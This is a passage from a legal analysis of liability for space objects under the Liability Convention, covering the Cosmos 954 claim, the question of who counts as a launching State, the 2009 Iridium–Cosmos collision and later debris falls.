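| Removing a radioactive fragment from a frozen lake | Yes | Yes |
| A survey flight that found a fragment | Arguable, as a first step in the repair | Yes |
| A survey flight over clean ground | No | Yes, if the search there was reasonable |
| Laboratory tests on fragments | Only if the results guided the clean-up | Yes, if done for safety |
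| Studying the satellite for its military secrets | No | No |
| Help that the United States gave without charge | No | No, because Canada did not pay for it |

Schwartz and Berlin estimated that helping Canada cost the United States about $2 million more than it would have spent anyway. Under the 1992 principles, Canada could have included that sum in its claim if the United States had billed Canada for it. Schwartz and Berlin also thought that any intelligence costs would have been inadmissible, so it matters why the laboratory tests were done.

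Phase I, when the Hercules aircraft did most of their flying, made up 73 per cent of the claim. As an illustration, if a quarter of the Phase I money and half of the Phase II money had gone on removing debris and cleaning the ground, Canada would have received about $1.9 million under the narrow reading and the full $6 million under the broad one.

The C$3 million that Canada accepted lies between these figures, but it isn't clear from the amount which reading the two governments had in mind. They may have agreed that the Convention covered removal and part of the search. Canada may have had a strong claim to the full amount it claimed and given up half to avoid more years of talks. Or the Soviet government may have thought it owed nothing and paid to end the dispute. This leaves a later claimant with very little to argue from. A reasoned award would have shown which costs the arbitrators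 accepted and why, and the claimant could have applied that reasoning to a different accident.

### A reactor on the Moon

The question has become more pressing because governments are again planning to use nuclear reactors in space. In January 2026, NASA and the US Department of Energy said they aimed to have one on the Moon by 2030. In *Nuclear Liability Beyond Earth*, a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, Bakiler and Ünüvar (2026) imagine an accident at such a reactor that damages a nearby rover and injures the people inside, with radioactive material eventually causing damage on Earth. They conclude that existing international law does not settle whether the state operating the reactor is liable.

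Part of their scenario is fairly easy to handle under the Liability Convention. The wrecked rover counts as property damage, and its occupants' injuries count as personal injury. If the rover belongs to another launching State, that State must prove fault, because the accident happened away from the Earth's surface. Liability for the damage on Earth would be absolute, provided the reactor counts as a space object. Perry thinks the term seems to include structures in space settlements.

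Bakiler and Ünüvar list "compensable damage" among the uncertainties that would remain, along with fault, the choice of court and the money available to pay. They also stress that the UN's nuclear principles do not create a compensation regime, which is a useful correction to Pedrazzi's view. The principles may help a tribunal decide whether a clean-up bill counts as damage, but a claimant still has the same non-binding procedure as before.

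Bakiler and Ünüvar consider two treaties on nuclear power plants potentially relevant. One is the Vienna Convention, which governments amended in 1997 to cover preventive measures and the cost of restoring a damaged environment. Such wording could have helped Canada's claim in 1979. But governments wrote these treaties for installations on Earth, and Bakiler and Ünüvar say that scholars and policymakers have yet to examine how the treaties interact with space law.

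Contaminated ground on the Moon would be a harder case than contaminated ground in Canada. Canada argued that the radiation had damaged its land. A state with a base near a lunar reactor could not argue this, because the Outer Space Treaty forbids any state to claim lunar territory. Suppose the fallout missed the state's equipment and crew but forced it to abandon the site and rebuild ten kilometres away, at a cost of $400 million. It would struggle to show any damage under Article I(a), because it would have lost only the use of ground it never owned.

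## Satellites with several launching states, or none that would admit it

A state that has suffered damage also needs a launching State to claim against. A country counts as one if it launches the object, procures the launch, or owns the territory or the facility used for it, and these can be four different countries.

Suppose a ministry in country A pays country B's space agency to launch a weather satellite. B launches the rocket from a pad that country C owns on the coast of country D. A has procured the launch, B has carried it out, C has provided the facility and D has provided the territory. If the rocket falls on a town in country E and does $60 million in damage, E can demand the full $60 million from any of the four, including D, which only leased out the land.

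Governments reviewed what counts as a launching state from 2000 to 2002 in a working group of the United Nations Legal Subcommittee. The group accepted that a state with a limited part in a launch can still owe the full compensation. Some delegations wanted different treatment for states that only lend their territory or facility, but the group only advised launch partners to agree on how to divide the compensation.

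Territory is usually the easiest link to prove. The facility link is harder. In *A new look at the "launching State"* (2002), Schrogl and Davies, the working group's chairman and secretary, found no simple answer to whether a state counts as a launching state if it only financed a launch site, or took one over when the owner defaulted. Even territory can be uncertain when an aircraft carries the rocket up and releases it over the ocean, as with the American Pegasus. If the launch begins at release, it may have happened over no state's territory. The few governments that reported a place for Pegasus launches named a point on dry land, which in effect treats the aircraft as part of the rocket.

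### Sold in orbit

All four links concern the launch, so a state that has one of them on launch day remains a launching state for as long as the object exists. If a company in state A launches a satellite from A in 2010 and sells it to a company in state C in 2020, and it falls on a school in state D in 2030, A must pay, although nobody in A has been able to steer the satellite for ten years.

It is less clear whether C also becomes liable, but one satellite's history suggests that it might. Britain registered BSB-1A with the UN after its launch from the United States in 1989. A buyer acquired it in orbit in 1996, and by 1999 Sweden had put it on its own register as Sirius 1. Under the 1975 Registration Convention only a launching State can register an object, so Sweden apparently considered itself one, although Schrogl and Davies knew of no Swedish part in the launch. They suggest that a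 buyer's state might qualify because it has benefited from the launch. That stretches the treaty a long way, since buying a satellite already in orbit is not procuring its launch. Even if Sweden became a launching State, Britain and the United States remained launching States too.

The Netherlands took the opposite position from Sweden. New Skies Satellites, a Dutch company, operated two communications satellites, NSS-7 and NSS-6, launched from Kourou in French Guiana in April and December 2002. A UN online index listed both as "for Netherlands". The Dutch government objected in a letter published by the UN, *Note verbale dated 29 July 2003* (2003). It said that people outside its jurisdiction and control had launched the satellites and put them in position before delivering them to New Skies, so the Netherlands was not a launching State. It did accept responsibility for their operation under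 Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, and jurisdiction over them under Article VIII.

When a satellite is delivered in orbit, the buyer can become its owner only weeks after launch. *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities* (2010), a Dutch list of satellites published by the United Nations, gives the dates for a later example, NSS-9. It left Kourou on 12 February 2009, reached its orbit on 13 March and became New Skies' property on 18 March, 34 days into a planned life of almost 15 years. New Skies still treated such launches as its own concern. In a press release, SpaceRef's *New Skies' NSS-6 pan-Asian Satellite Successfully Orbits Earth Following Ariane 4 Launch*, its chief executive called the launch a milestone in the company's strategic plan. The Dutch position is easier to defend if one looks only at the contract, under which New Skies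 bought a satellite and somebody else bought the launch.

France was certainly a launching State for NSS-6 and NSS-7, because Kourou is French territory. It has also told the United Nations that it is a launching State and carries out launches for national and foreign companies. The home state of the launch's buyer may have been another launching State. After delivery, New Skies had actual control of the satellites, under Dutch supervision.

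Neither satellite led to a claim. If the rocket had fallen on a foreign town, France would have paid. Compensation for a collision in orbit would have been much harder to get. If New Skies had ignored a warning and let NSS-6 hit a Brazilian satellite, Article III would have required Brazil to find a launching State that was itself at fault or was responsible for whoever was. France was a launching State but was not responsible for a Dutch operator's mistake, and the Netherlands, which was responsible for the operator, denied being a launching State. If the Dutch were right, Brazil would have had no claim under the Convention against either state, even if it proved that New Skies had been careless. It would have had to argue that the Netherlands had broken an obligation under the Outer Space Treaty, or sue the company.

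The question never went to a tribunal. When the operator retired NSS-7 to a higher orbit on 25 January 2024, almost 22 years after launch, the United Nations index still listed it as unregistered.

### Swarm: launched from India without an American licence

In 2017, Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American communications satellites, for permission to fly four experimental satellites called SpaceBees. Each was a quarter the size of a 10 cm cube. The FCC refused because they were too small to track reliably, even with radar reflectors. In a letter that SpaceNews quoted, an FCC official explained that other operators would have trouble judging whether to move out of the way.

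The SpaceBees flew anyway, on 12 January 2018, from Sriharikota in India. The Indian government owned the rocket, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Move fast and break things,' satellite edition* (2018). Swarm admitted what it had done only after the FCC had found out, according to the commission's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018). The company accepted a $900,000 penalty and a five-year compliance plan. Commissioner Michael O'Rielly thought the penalty was probably too small to deter anyone, though the bad press might (*Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*).

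India was a launching State on three grounds, since it supplied the rocket, the territory and the facility. The United States had not launched the satellites or provided a launch pad, so it was a launching State only if Swarm's purchase of the launch counted as American procurement. Just Security's *Rogue Satellites Launched Into Outer Space*, a legal analysis published before the penalty, describes the argument that it did as reasonable.

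Control over the SpaceBees was split among several parties. India could have refused to launch them, but it had not examined their safety as the FCC had. The United States had failed to stop Swarm, though it could punish the company afterwards. Spaceflight, the broker that arranged the launch, had relied on its customers to get their own licences. It promised to check for licences in future, according to *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch*. After launch, Swarm communicated with the satellites from ground stations in the US state of Georgia.

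If the rocket had crashed into a village in Sri Lanka, India would have owed full compensation. If a SpaceBee had wrecked a Japanese satellite, Japan could have cited the FCC's refusal as excellent evidence of Swarm's fault. That fault would have counted against the United States only if it was a launching State. To recover from India, Japan would have needed to show that India was itself at fault, perhaps for not asking whether its customer had a licence.

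Just Security argues that the United States did not breach its duty to supervise Swarm, because it had a licensing system and denied Swarm's application. That is convincing, but it would not have been a defense against Japan's claim, which would have rested on Swarm's fault, not the government's.

### Does a state "procure" what its companies buy?

Most commentators think a state procures a launch when one of its companies buys it. Pedrazzi, in *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, an article on international and national law, argues that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty attributes a company's space activities to its home state, so the state procures any launch the company buys. The history of Article VI supports this argument. The Soviet Union wanted to ban private activity in space, while the United States wanted to leave it unrestricted. As Pedrazzi recounts in the earlier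 encyclopedia entry, they compromised by allowing private activity and making states responsible for it.

France requires a permit from any French person or company that intends to procure a launch, which seems to support the broad reading. But Pedrazzi warns against inferring too much from such laws. A government may want to control an activity without accepting that it must pay for any resulting damage.

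The narrow reading relies on the wording of the definition, which refers to "a State which launches or procures the launching". The negotiators did not add companies, although Article VI already mentioned them. The Russian version is narrower. Its verb, *organizyet*, means that the state organizes the launch, as the Russian delegation pointed out in the working group. A company that pays for a little room on someone else's rocket has organized very little. The French version, *qui fait lancer*, is closer to "has it launched", which describes a paying customer well.

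According to Just Security, the Netherlands holds that a private operator's purchase cannot make the operator's home state liable, so the Dutch objection is not limited to satellites delivered in orbit. The Dutch list that includes NSS-9 also includes Delfi-C, a Technical University of Delft satellite launched from India in 2008. The list shows no transfer of ownership for Delfi-C, yet the Netherlands reported it, like the New Skies satellites, under the Outer Space Treaty rather than the Registration Convention, which would have implied that the Netherlands was a launching State.

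Pedrazzi once defended a minority view of Article VI. On this view, a state must authorize and supervise its companies, but a state that has done both can escape responsibility for a breach beyond its control. If that is right, the FCC's refusal would have given the United States a strong defence.

The broad reading is better, mainly because under the narrow one a government could easily avoid liability for a satellite by having a company buy the launch. But the text can also reasonably be read the Dutch way, and the working group declined to give an authoritative interpretation.

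The dispute often matters little for damage on the ground, since the state from whose territory the satellite was launched must pay in any case. It matters most in orbit, where the company's home state may be the only one answerable for the operator's mistake. This problem arose again in 2009, when a satellite launched from Kazakhstan for the American company Iridium was in a collision.

### A launch pad on the high seas

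Sea Launch, a private venture founded in 1995, launched from outside any state's territory. It fired Ukrainian and Russian rocket stages from a converted oil-drilling platform on the Equator, about 1,000 miles south of Hawaii, while the crew ran the launch from a ship a few miles away. *Launching Spacecraft from the Sea and the Outer Space Treaty* (Kerrest, 1997) gives the owners' shares as 40 per cent for Boeing, 25 per cent for Energia of Russia, 20 per cent for Kvaerner of Norway and 15 per cent for Yuzhnoye of Ukraine. The company was registered in the Cayman Islands, a British territory.

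The table follows Kerrest's analysis, written before the first launch in 1999.

| State | Link to the launch | Launching State? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Boeing led the venture | Yes |
| Russia | Energia directed the launch technically and supplied the third stage | Yes |
| United Kingdom | The company's Cayman registration | Probably |
| Liberia | Possible flag of the platform and ship | Yes, if they flew its flag |
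| Ukraine | Yuzhnoye supplied the two lower stages | Uncertain |
| Norway | Kvaerner supplied the platform and ship | Uncertain, more so under another flag |
| The customer's home state | Purchase of the launch | Depends on the meaning of "procure" |

Boeing and Energia had practical control, and the American government had legal control through a launch licence. Liberia would have had almost no control. A claimant could have demanded full compensation from any state that qualified as a launching state, and would sensibly have started with the United States, which had the money and required its licensees to carry insurance or prove that they could pay.

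A few writers cited in Pedrazzi's encyclopedia entry think private launches from the high seas fall outside the Convention. Read literally, the definition requires a state that launches or procures the launch, but in these cases companies do both, outside any state's territory. Most lawyers avoid that result by arguing, as they do for procurement, that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a company's launch its home state's launch. A ship's flag state can also qualify, because the definition includes a state whose facility is used for the launch.

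Kerrest was more worried about companies choosing their launching State. Rockets had always flown from the territory of a technically and economically powerful country, which could not avoid being liable. Kerrest called this the "lock" in the system. A company launching at sea can choose its place of registration and its flag, much as shipowners register in countries with lax rules. Sea Launch did not escape the lock this way, but the reason had little to do with space law. The United States had used trade agreements to limit sales of cheap Russian and Ukrainian rockets, so that they would not undercut its own, with an exception for ventures that an American company led and the American government licensed. A venture without those rockets, or without an American partner, might have left a much poorer state liable.

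### Liability without control

The best argument for such a broad test is that a victim can nearly always find a state that can pay. A farmer whose barn was burned down by a piece of falling rocket cannot know who bought the launch or who owned the pad. With four possible launching States, the farmer's government can choose the richest, and if one of the others cannot pay, the loss falls on a partner that chose to join the venture. The test also gives a state a reason to inspect a rocket before allowing its territory to be used for the launch.

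However, a state can owe a great deal for an accident it could not have prevented. Schrogl and Davies point out that a procuring state may know little about the rocket, because export controls keep the design secret. The state may then demand excessive insurance to be safe. If three states do this for one launch, the company has to deal with all three and meet the highest requirement.

The objection is strongest after a satellite is sold in orbit. The seller's state remains absolutely liable for damage on the ground until the satellite comes down, perhaps decades later, but only the buyer's state can now order a safe descent. The seller's state does have some control before the sale. Belgium, for example, may refuse to approve a transfer to a foreign operator unless the operator's home state agrees to indemnify it, as Pedrazzi's article explains. That helps only if the seller's state requires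 its approval for the sale, and even with an indemnity, Belgium would still owe the victim compensation.

If liability depended only on who currently controls a satellite, Belgium would not be liable, but companies could also sell ageing satellites into countries that could never pay for the damage. A better rule would make the buyer's state liable in addition to the original launching States. The victim could still claim against the launching States, and the state able to prevent the accident would have a reason to do so. A liability rule for AI models, which are much easier to transfer than satellites, would need the same addition.

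Governments have not gone that far. In a 2004 resolution, the General Assembly recommended inviting states to report how they handle transfers in orbit and asked them to consider harmonizing their practices, according to the United Nations' published draft.

### How states divide the bill

Article V of the Liability Convention has no formula for the partners' shares, so prudent partners agree on them before launch.

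Under China's agreements, which divide liability in the usual way, China pays for accidents until the satellite is correctly in orbit, and the state with jurisdiction and control over the satellite pays after that. Suppose, in the weather satellite example, that B had made such an agreement with A and the rocket failed six minutes after lift-off. The victim's state, E, may still collect its $60 million from A. A then recovers the money from B under their agreement, but bears the loss if B cannot or will not pay.

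The United States and China signed an agreement on 17 December 1988, before Chinese rockets launched the AUSSAT and AsiaSat communications satellites and three days before China joined the Liability Convention. JAXA's *Memorandum of Agreement on Liability for Satellite Launches* (1988) reproduces the text. China promised to reimburse the United States for anything it had to pay under the Convention. In return, the United States needed China's approval for the members it chose if a dispute went to a Claims Commission, which is reasonable, since China would be paying.

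Britain also had an interest, because AsiaSat was based in Hong Kong, then a British territory. *Draft Passage for Inclusion in Note*, a British draft from around 1990, mentions an assurance, passed on by the company, that China would be responsible for all damage from the launch. In June 1994, Britain obtained a formal agreement with China for three later satellites. The agreement's title, as given in the United Nations' *No. 32217. United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland and China* (2000), limits it to damage "during the launch stage".

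Such agreements work only between governments that know they are launching something together. The United States could not have negotiated one with India for the SpaceBees, because it had refused permission and did not know they were on the rocket. Just Security suggested that the two governments could still make a retroactive agreement, but by then India would have had little reason to take on any of the American share.

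## The 2009 satellite collision and the problem of proving fault

At 16:56 GMT on 10 February 2009, the American satellite Iridium 33 and the Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 collided at 11.7 km per second, 789 km above northern Siberia. It was the first known collision between two intact satellites. Iridium 33 was one of 66 satellites that Iridium, a private company, used to carry telephone calls. Cosmos 2251, a military communications satellite launched in 1993, had stopped working around 1995 and had no engine.

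American trackers had catalogued 1,632 fragments by 1 December, according to Wang's *Analysis of Debris from the Collision of the Cosmos 2251* (2010). By June 2012 the count was 2,201, of which 315 had fallen out of orbit, according to *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision* (2009, later updated), a page on the satellite-tracking site CelesTrak. CelesTrak expected more than half of the Iridium fragments to stay in orbit for over a century. In March 2012 a piece of Cosmos 2251 passed about 120 metres from the International Space Station, whose crew of six had taken shelter in their Soyuz capsules.

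Neither government made a claim, and the one-year deadline passed in February 2010. The collision is still the best available test of Article III, the Liability Convention's fault rule for damage in orbit.

### What anyone knew beforehand

SOCRATES, a free online warning service, included the two satellites in all 14 of its reports in the week before the collision, with predicted distances from 117 metres to 1.8 km. The last report, less than two hours before the collision, predicted that they would pass 584 metres apart, which ranked only 152nd among the closest approaches. Iridium's fleet alone had more than a thousand predicted passes within 5 km that week, and CelesTrak concluded that nobody could have picked out the dangerous one from public data.

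The US military had a much more precise catalogue, which it kept private. Every day it checked a fixed list of satellites against this catalogue, starting with crewed spacecraft and important military satellites. Weeden, who had trained orbital analysts for the US Air Force, wrote in *Billiards in space* (2009) that the main limit on the list's length was a shortage of trained analysts.

Iridium knew, as the military did not, that Iridium 33 had fired its thruster at 07:10 and 08:00 GMT that morning to move back into line with its neighbours. Shepperd explains in *Subsequent Assessment of the Collision between Iridium 33 and COSMOS 2251* (2023) that the two burns raised the satellite's orbit by only 8.3 metres but put it on course for Cosmos 2251. Weeden had correctly dismissed the theory that Iridium 33 moved to dodge something else, but he did so because the public data showed no appreciable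 change in its position. Those data were off by a kilometre or two and could easily hide a small burn.

In 2011 Iridium and the military combined their archived data to see what they could have known. On 9 February, the day Iridium planned the burns, the military's data alone showed practically no chance of a collision. With Iridium's orbit estimate and planned burns added, the company's standard method for those satellites gave a chance of about 3 per cent, some 300 times the 1-in-10,000 level that operators commonly treat as dangerous. Shepperd works for Iridium and blames the lack of data sharing rather than the company. But the calculation is more believable because it also shows that Iridium's own burn led to the collision.

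### Was Iridium at fault for not avoiding the collision?

Russia blamed Iridium for not moving its working satellite out of the way of one that could not move. Iridium replied that it had no duty to avoid a collision even if it knew one was coming, according to The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later* (2012). But if an operator could knowingly let its satellite hit another without being at fault, Article III would have almost no use.

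Iridium's factual defence was better. Iridium said the collision had taken it by surprise, as Satellite Today's *More Space Collisions Could Turn Low Earth Orbit Into A Shooting Gallery* (2009) reported, and that it could have moved its satellite if someone had given it a precise warning.

The Convention does not define fault, so von der Dunk (2009), in *Too-Close Encounters of the Third-Party Kind*, starts from a dictionary definition and concludes that fault requires a choice between courses of action and enough knowledge to choose well. Mejia-Kaiser (2009), in *Collision Course*, uses negligence to reach a similar test, under which a tribunal would ask whether the operator knew or could have known of the danger and whether it could reasonably have done something about it.

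Of the two operators, only Iridium could have moved its satellite, so the dispute would have been about what Iridium knew. Its critics could point to what John Campbell, one of its vice-presidents, said at a forum in 2007. Campbell said that the military was reporting about 400 passes within 5 km each week, put the risk of a collision on each pass at one in 50 million, and described the company's response as "grit our teeth and hold our breath". By those figures, the chance of a collision over ten years was about 0.4 per cent. The Space Review's *Billiards in space*, the second part of Weeden's article, argues that Iridium took less care than other operators. In 2008, for example, the French space agency received 881 alerts for 15 satellites and moved a satellite twice.

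But Campbell also said that the warnings were so imprecise that a manoeuvre might cause a collision as easily as prevent one. Mejia-Kaiser points out that operators could ask the military to check a particular approach against its precise catalogue. The later reconstruction suggests that such a check would not have helped on 9 February unless Iridium had also sent the military the details of its planned burn, and Shepperd says that companies had no channel for doing so. It is hard to call Iridium careless for failing to combine two sets of data when it had no access to one of them.

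The American government's own conduct could also count as fault. Mejia-Kaiser argues that a launching State can be liable if its officials knew of the danger and failed to tell the company. But the American military did not know about the burn and could not have detected it in time to foresee the collision.

Even if Russia had proved fault, it would have had trouble showing a loss. Mejia-Kaiser reads the drafting history to mean that the Convention protects only working satellites, and thinks Cosmos 2251 was worthless. Von der Dunk thinks the owner of a dead satellite may still decide it has value, but accepts that a claim for it would look perverse.

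### Was Russia at fault for leaving a dead satellite in orbit?

The United States had the more natural claim, since an American company had lost a working satellite. Some commentators argued that Russia was at fault for letting Cosmos 2251 become debris. The satellite had no engine and could not have left its orbit when it failed, so the fault would have to lie in the decision to launch it without one.

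International law did not forbid that in 1993. The Outer Space Treaty required states to avoid harmful contamination of space, but von der Dunk reads this as a duty to try, and the treaty doesn't mention dead satellites. Russia would have been more clearly at fault if its trackers had seen a serious risk and failed to warn Iridium. Russia denied knowing of any such risk, which is plausible given that even the American military had missed the burn.

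Debris guidelines would not have helped the United States much either. The main space agencies adopted a set in 2002, and the General Assembly endorsed the UN's version in December 2007. Both sets recommend moving satellites out of crowded orbits at the end of their working lives, but they are not binding and came years after Cosmos 2251 failed. The agencies' guidelines also advise operators to consider moving a satellite when orbital data show a collision risk, which Russia could have cited against Iridium.

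A guideline that isn't binding can still be useful evidence. A court deciding whether a builder was careless may look at what careful builders normally do, even if no law requires it. Mejia-Kaiser expected that growing use of the guidelines would set a standard of care in the same way. That argument would be much stronger for a satellite abandoned in 2025 than for one that stopped working in 1995.

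| Alleged fault | Evidence needed | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Iridium failed to avoid the collision | Its burn plan and orbit records, with the precise catalogue | Iridium and the US military |
| Russia launched a satellite that could not leave its orbit | Design files and the reasons for the choice | Russia |
| Russia failed to warn Iridium | Its tracking data and internal messages | Russia |
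| Either side ignored debris guidelines | The guidelines, and what the operator could have done | The guidelines were public; each operator held the rest |

Each side therefore held most of the evidence of its own fault. Mejia-Kaiser suggests a partial remedy from the Corfu Channel case, in which British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice accepted that a victim may rely more freely on indirect evidence when the other state has exclusive control of the place where the events occurred. Such evidence helps if it points to one conclusion, but either operator's carelessness can cause a satellite collision, and a collision can also happen when neither was careless.

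The Convention's deadline for claims made the problem of proving fault worse. Iridium and the military combined their records in 2011, a year after the deadline had passed. The Convention gives a claimant extra time to revise its damage figures, but it doesn't extend the deadline for a state that learns only later who was at fault.

Based on what is now known, a tribunal would probably have found neither side at fault, and each would have borne its own loss. Both sides also had practical reasons not to pursue a claim. Iridium had a spare satellite in orbit, and Russia had lost nothing useful.

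### A Russian rocket under both satellites

A Russian Proton rocket launched Iridium 33 from Baikonur in September 1997, as Shepperd and von der Dunk confirm. Russia was therefore a launching State of both satellites. Kazakhstan was also a launching State of Iridium 33, because Baikonur is on its territory. The United States, which had not registered the satellite, was a launching State only if Iridium's purchase of the launch counted as American procurement.

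Article III applies when one launching State's space object damages another's. Von der Dunk concludes that it could not apply here because Russia was a launching State of both satellites. That is convincing for a Russian claim, since Russia would have been seeking compensation for harm done by an object it had launched.

The argument is less convincing for an American claim. Iridium 33 had at least one launching State besides Russia, so a Russian object damaged an object of "another launching State" in the ordinary sense. Article VIII would then have let the United States claim for its company's loss. It would be odd to excuse Russia from liability for Cosmos 2251 because it had sold the launch of Iridium 33.

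### Why operators get less protection

According to Hailbronner's *Liability for Damage Caused by Spacecraft* (1970), most delegates who negotiated the Convention wanted absolute liability because spaceflight was especially dangerous and negligence would be hard to prove. Those reasons also apply in orbit, where nobody can inspect the wreckage. The argument for a different rule there is that operators, unlike people on the ground, create the risk of collision together and accept it when they launch.

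Suppose state A's satellite is worth $300 million and state B's is worth $20 million, and they collide although both operators were careful. If each state were absolutely liable to the other, A would owe $20 million and B would owe $300 million. B would owe more only because A's satellite was more expensive. The fault rule instead leaves each owner to insure its own satellite.

This reasoning works well when both satellites are operational, because each owner has something to lose. The owner of a dead satellite has nothing to lose and so has little reason to worry about a collision, while everyone else has to steer around it. Around 2019, roughly 3,000 of the 5,000 satellites in orbit were dead.

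Operators also face risks they did not create. In one week of August 2009, CelesTrak counted 141 predicted passes within 5 km between collision debris and the satellites of Orbcomm, another communications company. Orbcomm had accepted the ordinary risks of its orbit, but that is a weak reason to make it prove fault in somebody else's crash. It is an even weaker reason to require such proof from a country launching its first satellite into orbits where others have already left debris. Weeden counted about 40 countries operating satellites in 2009, many without the means to track other objects.

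Absolute liability for every collision would go too far, as the $300 million example shows. A better rule would keep fault liability but require the launching State of a dead satellite to prove that it had taken reasonable steps to dispose of it. That State has the design files and would then have to produce them. The rule would have to apply the standards of the time to old satellites, or it would punish decisions that were lawful and common when governments made them.

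### If the debris had hurt someone on the ground

The two countries could still face claims after the missed deadline. Suppose that in 2031 a piece of metal crashes through the roof of a pump factory in Argentina, injuring two workers and causing $12 million in damage. Investigators trace it to the 2009 collision but cannot tell which satellite it came from.

Under Article IV, that would not matter, and Argentina could demand the full $12 million from Russia. Argentina would have a year from the accident to file its claim.

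Fault would matter only when the states divided the bill. If the United States counted as a launching State and a tribunal found Iridium's side three-quarters at fault because of the burn, that side would bear $9 million. If nobody could establish the degree of fault, each side would bear $6 million. Russia and Kazakhstan also helped launch Iridium 33, so the United States could ask them to contribute to its side's share.

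If the United States was not a launching State, Russia would probably bear the whole cost, because it has agreed to reimburse Kazakhstan for international claims arising from launches at Baikonur.

If the metal had instead hit an Argentine satellite, Argentina would have had to prove that Russia or the United States was at fault. It would have needed the same records that those two countries lacked in 2009, though it had even less to do with the collision than they did.

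### When an outsider causes the crash

Suppose a hacker takes control of country A's satellite and steers it into country B's, and the wreckage does $40 million in damage in country C. If neither A nor B was at fault, B loses its satellite and still bears half of C's compensation, $20 million, while the Convention imposes no liability on the hacker.

Critics think it is a basic mistake to hold the launching state liable regardless of who controlled the object. At sea, a state that captures a ship also takes over responsibility for it. They add that governments will resist paying for an attack they did not commit, and that the attacker has no reason to stop. Perry also counts cyberattacks among the new risks that space law must deal with.

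The criticism is right about B, which did nothing except own the satellite that the hacker hit, but it is a much weaker reason to take away C's claim. C may never identify the hacker, and A at least chose how well to protect its satellite. A sensible amendment would keep C's right to compensation and give A and B a claim against any state behind the attack. General international law may already allow such a claim if A and B can prove that a state directed the hacker, which is often the hardest part.

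If the wreckage harms nobody on the ground, B can recover the cost of its satellite only by showing that A's side was careless in protecting the hijacked one. A's side holds the security records B needs to prove this.

### Defining fault by traffic rules and tracking data

Von der Dunk proposed a binding duty to limit debris, so that a breach could establish fault. Mejia-Kaiser proposed a "duty to be informed", under which operators would have to join a shared tracking network and a tribunal would treat them as knowing any warnings the network had available. Iridium could then no longer defend itself by saying it had not known.

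*Space Liability* (Bratu, Makapela and colleagues, copyright 2025), a collection of short essays from the International Institute of Space Law, includes a newer proposal by Gabriele Redigonda. Redigonda would measure a state's care against the UN's 2019 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities and any future traffic rules, using tracking data as evidence of compliance. The guidelines would remain voluntary at first but could become binding customary law as tribunals relied on them.

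Much of this is already practical for working satellites. Since 2009 Iridium has sent its planned burns to the US military, which checks them against its catalogue and returns warnings. If an operator today received the 3 per cent warning that the 2011 reconstruction produced and went ahead with the burn, a claimant would have a strong case. When both satellites are working, their operators would still need a rule on which one should move, because both could dodge in the same direction.

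Tracking data are much less useful against the owner of a dead satellite. They can show where Cosmos 2251 was on 10 February 2009, but not why it failed in 1995 or whether its designers could have given it an engine. Redigonda also expects states to have trouble agreeing on how to use the data to check compliance. The United States supplies its warnings "as is", without guaranteeing their accuracy, and a state accused based on American data would want to examine the measurements behind them. Shepperd warns that some operators still do not exchange data because of barriers between their countries, so after the next collision each side could again have only part of the evidence.

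## Debris that fell on people's land without a treaty claim

A claim between the two governments over the 2009 collision would have required proof of fault. But if falling debris breaks someone's roof, the Liability Convention requires the launching State to pay, however careful its engineers were. Even so, the law firm Taylor Wessing's *From orbit to courtroom* finds that only the Cosmos 954 case has triggered the Convention's formal procedure.

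The table compares seven other falls.

| Fall | Launching State | Damage | Both states parties? | Demand | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skylab, Western Australia, 1979 | United States | Scattered debris, no injuries | Yes | $400 littering fine | A radio presenter's listeners, in 2009 |
| Long March 5B, Côte d'Ivoire, 2020 | China | A 12-metre pipe landed in a village | Apparently not | None known | Nobody, as far as is known |
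| Space station part, Florida, March 2024 | United States | Holes in a roof and a floor | Irrelevant, since the victims were American | About $98,600 | NASA paid $44,151 |
| Metal ring, Kenya, December 2024 | Not established | A 500 kg ring landed in a village | Kenya is a party | None known | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Starship, Turks and Caicos, January 2025 | United States | Debris on beaches and roads, one damaged car | Yes, through Britain | Safer flights and more warning | SpaceX helped plan the recovery; who paid for the car is unclear |
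| Starship, Bahamas, March 2025 | United States | About 400 pounds of debris | Apparently not | Clean-up and an investigation | SpaceX |
| Starship, Mexico, 2024 to 2026 | United States | About two tonnes of debris recovered | Yes | Removal of debris, relocation of launches | No compensation known |

### Losses too small for a diplomatic note

Skylab, the first American space station, came down over Western Australia in July 1979, six months after Canada filed its claim for Cosmos 954. Several pieces landed around Esperance, and the local council fined NASA $400 for littering. NASA did not pay, and thirty years later a Californian radio presenter paid the fine with money raised from listeners.

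A council cannot bring a claim under the Convention, and a littering fine is a penalty, not compensation. To make a claim, the Australian government would have had to find someone who had suffered damage, such as a broken fence or a dead sheep, and seek compensation from the United States on that person's behalf. It had little reason to do so for a few hundred dollars.

The owner of a damaged car in the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory in the Caribbean, was in a similar position in January 2025, after Starship, the very large rocket that SpaceX is testing from Texas, exploded on its seventh flight. Heise online's *Exploded Starship* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, confirmed that debris had damaged the car. The United States was clearly the launching State, and Britain could have claimed. But if the repair cost $3,000, the time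 British officials needed to collect the evidence, draft a diplomatic note and negotiate with the State Department would soon have cost more than the car.

In May 2020 the empty core of a Chinese Long March 5B rocket came down over Africa and the Atlantic, the biggest uncontrolled re-entry since a Soviet space station fell in 1991. A 12-metre pipe from it landed in the village of Mahounou in Côte d'Ivoire. The country appears not to have joined the Liability Convention, so it would have had to rely on general international law, without the treaty's absolute liability. China was also an important lender to Côte d'Ivoire, though there is no public evidence that this influenced the government.

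### A ring without an owner

On 30 December 2024 a metal ring about 2.5 metres across fell on Mukuku, a village in Makueni County, Kenya. The Kenya Space Agency judged it to be part of a rocket, but nobody has publicly established whose rocket it was, so Kenya had no state to claim against under the Convention's absolute liability rule.

Kenya has longer to file than most claimants would, because its one-year filing period does not start until it could reasonably have identified the launching State. If an engineer matched the ring to a particular rocket in 2028, Kenya could probably still claim.

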